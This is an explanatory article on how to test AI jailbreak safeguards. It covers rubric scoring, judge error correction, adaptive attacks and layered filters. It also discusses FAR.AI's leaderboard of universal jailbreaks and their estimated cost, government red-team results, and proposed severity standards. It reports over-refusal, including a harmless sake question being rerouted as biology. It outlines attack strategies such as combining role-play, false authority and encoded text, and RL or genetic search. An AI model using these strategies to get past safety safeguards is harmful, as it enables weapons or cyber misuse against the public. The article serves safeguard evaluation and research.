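A rubric lists the harmful details that a complete answer would contain. Safety advice and other harmless content earn no points. Timm and colleagues wrote their rubrics by collecting ten answers to each request from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and extracting the key information. They followed the method Sharma and colleagues used for Constitutional Classifiers. An attack succeeds on a request only if a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, gives the answer at least 0.75 out of 1 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and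 0.5 for the share of rubric points it contains.

An answer can score well on a rubric for detail and still be wrong. Gleave describes conflicting evidence on how much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy. Kristina Nikolić, Florian Tramèr and their group at ETH Zurich measured losses of up to 92% on a model trained to refuse maths questions, while Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. A tester can measure the loss directly by applying the attack to harmless questions with known answers, as Cunningham and colleagues did with GPQA.

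Every automatic judge makes mistakes, and their effect depends on how strong the safeguard is. If r is the true success rate, m the share of real successes that the judge misses and f the share of failures that it counts as successes, then:

measured rate = r · (1 − m) + (1 − r) · f

The FAR.AI team labeled 600 answers to check their judge. After rechecking the disagreements, they estimated that the judge misses 23.6% of real jailbreaks (m) and wrongly flags 2.3% of other answers (f). At these error rates, a safeguard that really fails 50% of the time appears to fail 39% of the time, and one that really fails 2% of the time appears to fail 3.8% of the time. In the second case, about 60% of the apparent jailbreaks are the judge's mistakes. A person should therefore read every apparent success against a strong safeguard, as Nasr and colleagues did.

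### Measuring the model without the safeguard

Mia and colleagues argue that a low attack success rate is misleading on its own, because modern models already refuse many harmful requests. The test therefore needs to measure how much protection the safeguard adds. The tester runs the same attacks with and without it, and also sends the harmful requests without any attack.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, uses the term "Resilience Gap" for the difference between a system's share of safe answers before and during an attack. The gap needs to appear next to the original scores because a system that falls from 60% safe answers to 50% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 85%, but is much less safe.

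Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counted a request as answered if any attempt worked. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. All four systems normally refuse these requests, so nearly all later successes must come from the attacks.

Scoring only an agent's final answer isn't enough. Mia and colleagues found that the agent's plans, stored memories and tool calls could stay unsafe even when a filter had made the final response harmless.

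### Fixed attacks first, then adaptive ones

Testing a safeguard against a fixed set of known attacks takes little effort and is easy to repeat after every update. If the safeguard fails, there is no need for a more laborious test. Passing proves much less, because the builder may have trained on similar attacks and because nobody wrote these prompts to defeat this particular safeguard.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the best prompts to write the next batch. Against an output classifier, the attacker should give high scores to harmful answers that the classifier scores low. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, such as reinforcement learning, genetic search and human testing, because gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable.

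Such attacks bypassed 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the reported success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero.

One failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a safeguard holds, since the attacker may have been unskilled or stopped too early. A tester can check for this by first running the same attack on a safeguard with known weaknesses. If the attack fails there too, it is probably too weak to be a useful test.

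### False refusals and the contribution of each layer

A system that refuses everything would pass all of these attack tests, so testers also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests. Real traffic shows how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, but it contains few of the difficult cases, which testers can get by using harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark with 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, pairs each prompt with a harmless version. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of help on harmless requests of the same type, giving more weight to refusals. A single score is convenient for ranking models, but a builder setting a threshold needs to see the two rates separately.

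To find out what one layer contributes, the tester switches it off and repeats the attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed against a model with no filters. An input filter alone stops 800 of them, an output filter alone also stops 800, and 700 attacks are in both groups.

| Active filters | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Input only | 200 |
| Output only | 200 |
| Both | 100 |

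Each filter looks excellent alone, but adding the second stops only 100 more attacks. If their mistakes were independent, just 40 attacks would get past both. The overlap in their mistakes matters more than either filter's own success rate.

Gleave warns in the podcast that activation probes can increase this overlap when several defences depend on the same activations. In Constitutional Classifiers++, however, the probe agreed less with the large text classifier than a small text classifier did. The overlap seems to depend on the particular layers, so a builder has to measure it. The attackers should also be allowed to adapt again after each change, because prompts they developed against the full system may not work best against what remains.

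### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of four hosted models, based on several hundred thousand prompts. Timm and colleagues started with 67 known techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, most of them adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

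Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 other requests. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 were called universal. The first stage discards few effective attacks. An attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it, compared with 19% for one that works 30% of the time.

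The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The last column shows the average share of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak that the service blocked before the model wrote anything.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random | Plain requests blocked before generation |
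|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists | 100% |

Expertise made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

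Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak for biology. Gleave says this is because developers worked on biology first and because a clear line is easier to draw there than in chemistry. The scoring may also have contributed. The judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, so an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% bar. Timm and colleagues argue that judging errors don't affect the comparison between models, which seems right given the size of the gap, but the comparison between domains is less certain. Still, both services blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before generation, so at least some of the extra protection for biology is real.

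FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily found version of the tested attacks should reliably make a system help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. A system that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already stop with publicly described methods. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which take more resources to run, so a system can pass and still be insecure.

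### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on testing a model with random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack as one that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, since it lists no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and counts any attack that passed in a single domain. The announcement gives a figure of $24 for cyber alone.

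An attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to pay to confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues model this with a second estimate, which can be written in simplified form as:

cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · n · d

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of attacks that pass a quick check on 8 requests, and n is the average number of attacks tried before one proves universal. Confirming that an attack is universal takes 103 requests. The factor d raises the estimate when many successful attacks are variations on one idea, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

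Suppose an attempt costs $0.10, 10% of attacks pass the quick check, one attack in 50 is universal, and d is 2. Each attack then takes an average of 17.5 attempts, and the total is $0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $175. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 in chemistry and $206 in cyber, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. Both ranges exclude biology.

When no attack succeeds, the tests can give only a lower limit. If a share p of all random attacks were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so with 95% confidence, at most about one random attack in 333 is universal. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a cost of at least $14,200.

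That figure depends more on the size of the test than on the two models. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It is also a limit only on the average cost. If one attack in 333 worked, about a quarter of attackers would find a working attack within their first 100 tries. The figure assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and draws attacks at random, so someone with a better method could pay far less.

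### Why the leaderboard rates the whole system

FAR.AI sent its prompts through each developer's public interface. An input filter, the model's own refusal, a monitor on its reasoning or an output classifier could have stopped a failed attack, and the success rates don't show which did. The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, whose service blocked every undisguised harmful request before the model wrote anything, so the output-side safeguards had nothing to check. Some of the disguised requests may have got further, but the published results don't separate those out.

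Running attacks against the whole system is a sensible way to compare products, because customers use the whole system. But it doesn't measure how well the output classifier works on its own. Measuring that requires running the attacks with the input filter switched off, which only the operator can do.

The leaderboard also leaves out false refusals. Anthropic had given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin, and Gleave says that when he asked how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. Fable 5's perfect result may therefore come partly from blocking a lot of harmless chemistry and biology questions, which many companies couldn't accept.

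It is also hard to compare open-weight models fairly with closed ones. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker could do with each, but it compares a complete system with a bare model. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of its first version while it works out a fair standard. According to Gleave, its testers have never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

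### Government tests and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with skilled people who adapt their attacks. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI, which used fixed attacks, found no universal jailbreak in the same model. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's test, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

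The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also had universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, according to the institute's finding, which OpenAI published on 9 July 2026. These tasks included long ones in which the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* that the testers often needed only hours, though they had privileged access that an ordinary user wouldn't have. OpenAI did not dispute the finding and said it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but it did not describe the fixes. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

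FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI's announcement. The fixes may have helped it pass, but the results probably differ mainly because of the testing methods. FAR.AI used attacks prepared in advance, while the institute's testers could learn from each failure. The estimate of more than $14,000 therefore shouldn't be read as the price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol in general.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies reported that his team had broken every leading model it tested, but that dedicated safety engineering had made this much harder. Gleave estimates that the best-protected systems from OpenAI and Anthropic now take a determined expert weeks to break.

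The leaderboard's July results don't cover the models released in the autumn. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has figures for some of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

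These rates matter even though they look low, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in chemistry after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. One success is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's.

Averages also hide differences between attackers. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 human testers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 1,179 of them ever succeeded, but those who did averaged 133 successes each. A test with a few unskilled testers could easily miss what a skilled tester would find.

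### Towards a common standard

Testers also need a way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before then, but it would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

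The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities.

A shared scale would help only if somebody applies it impartially. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that developers grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to play them down. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and inform every affected company. The conflict of interest they describe is real, though Gleave also has an interest here, since FAR.AI tests models for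 many developers.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations for reporting safeguard tests. Developers would publish false refusal rates and results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk. They would also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards. They would explain how protection will increase as models become more capable, and how they reassess it after new findings. Vetted researchers would get access with fewer restrictions but more oversight.

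GovAI also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, would need separate results because their safeguards differ. The proposal includes a first sketch of "safeguard levels" that would combine test results with access controls and monitoring after release, which most current evaluations leave out.
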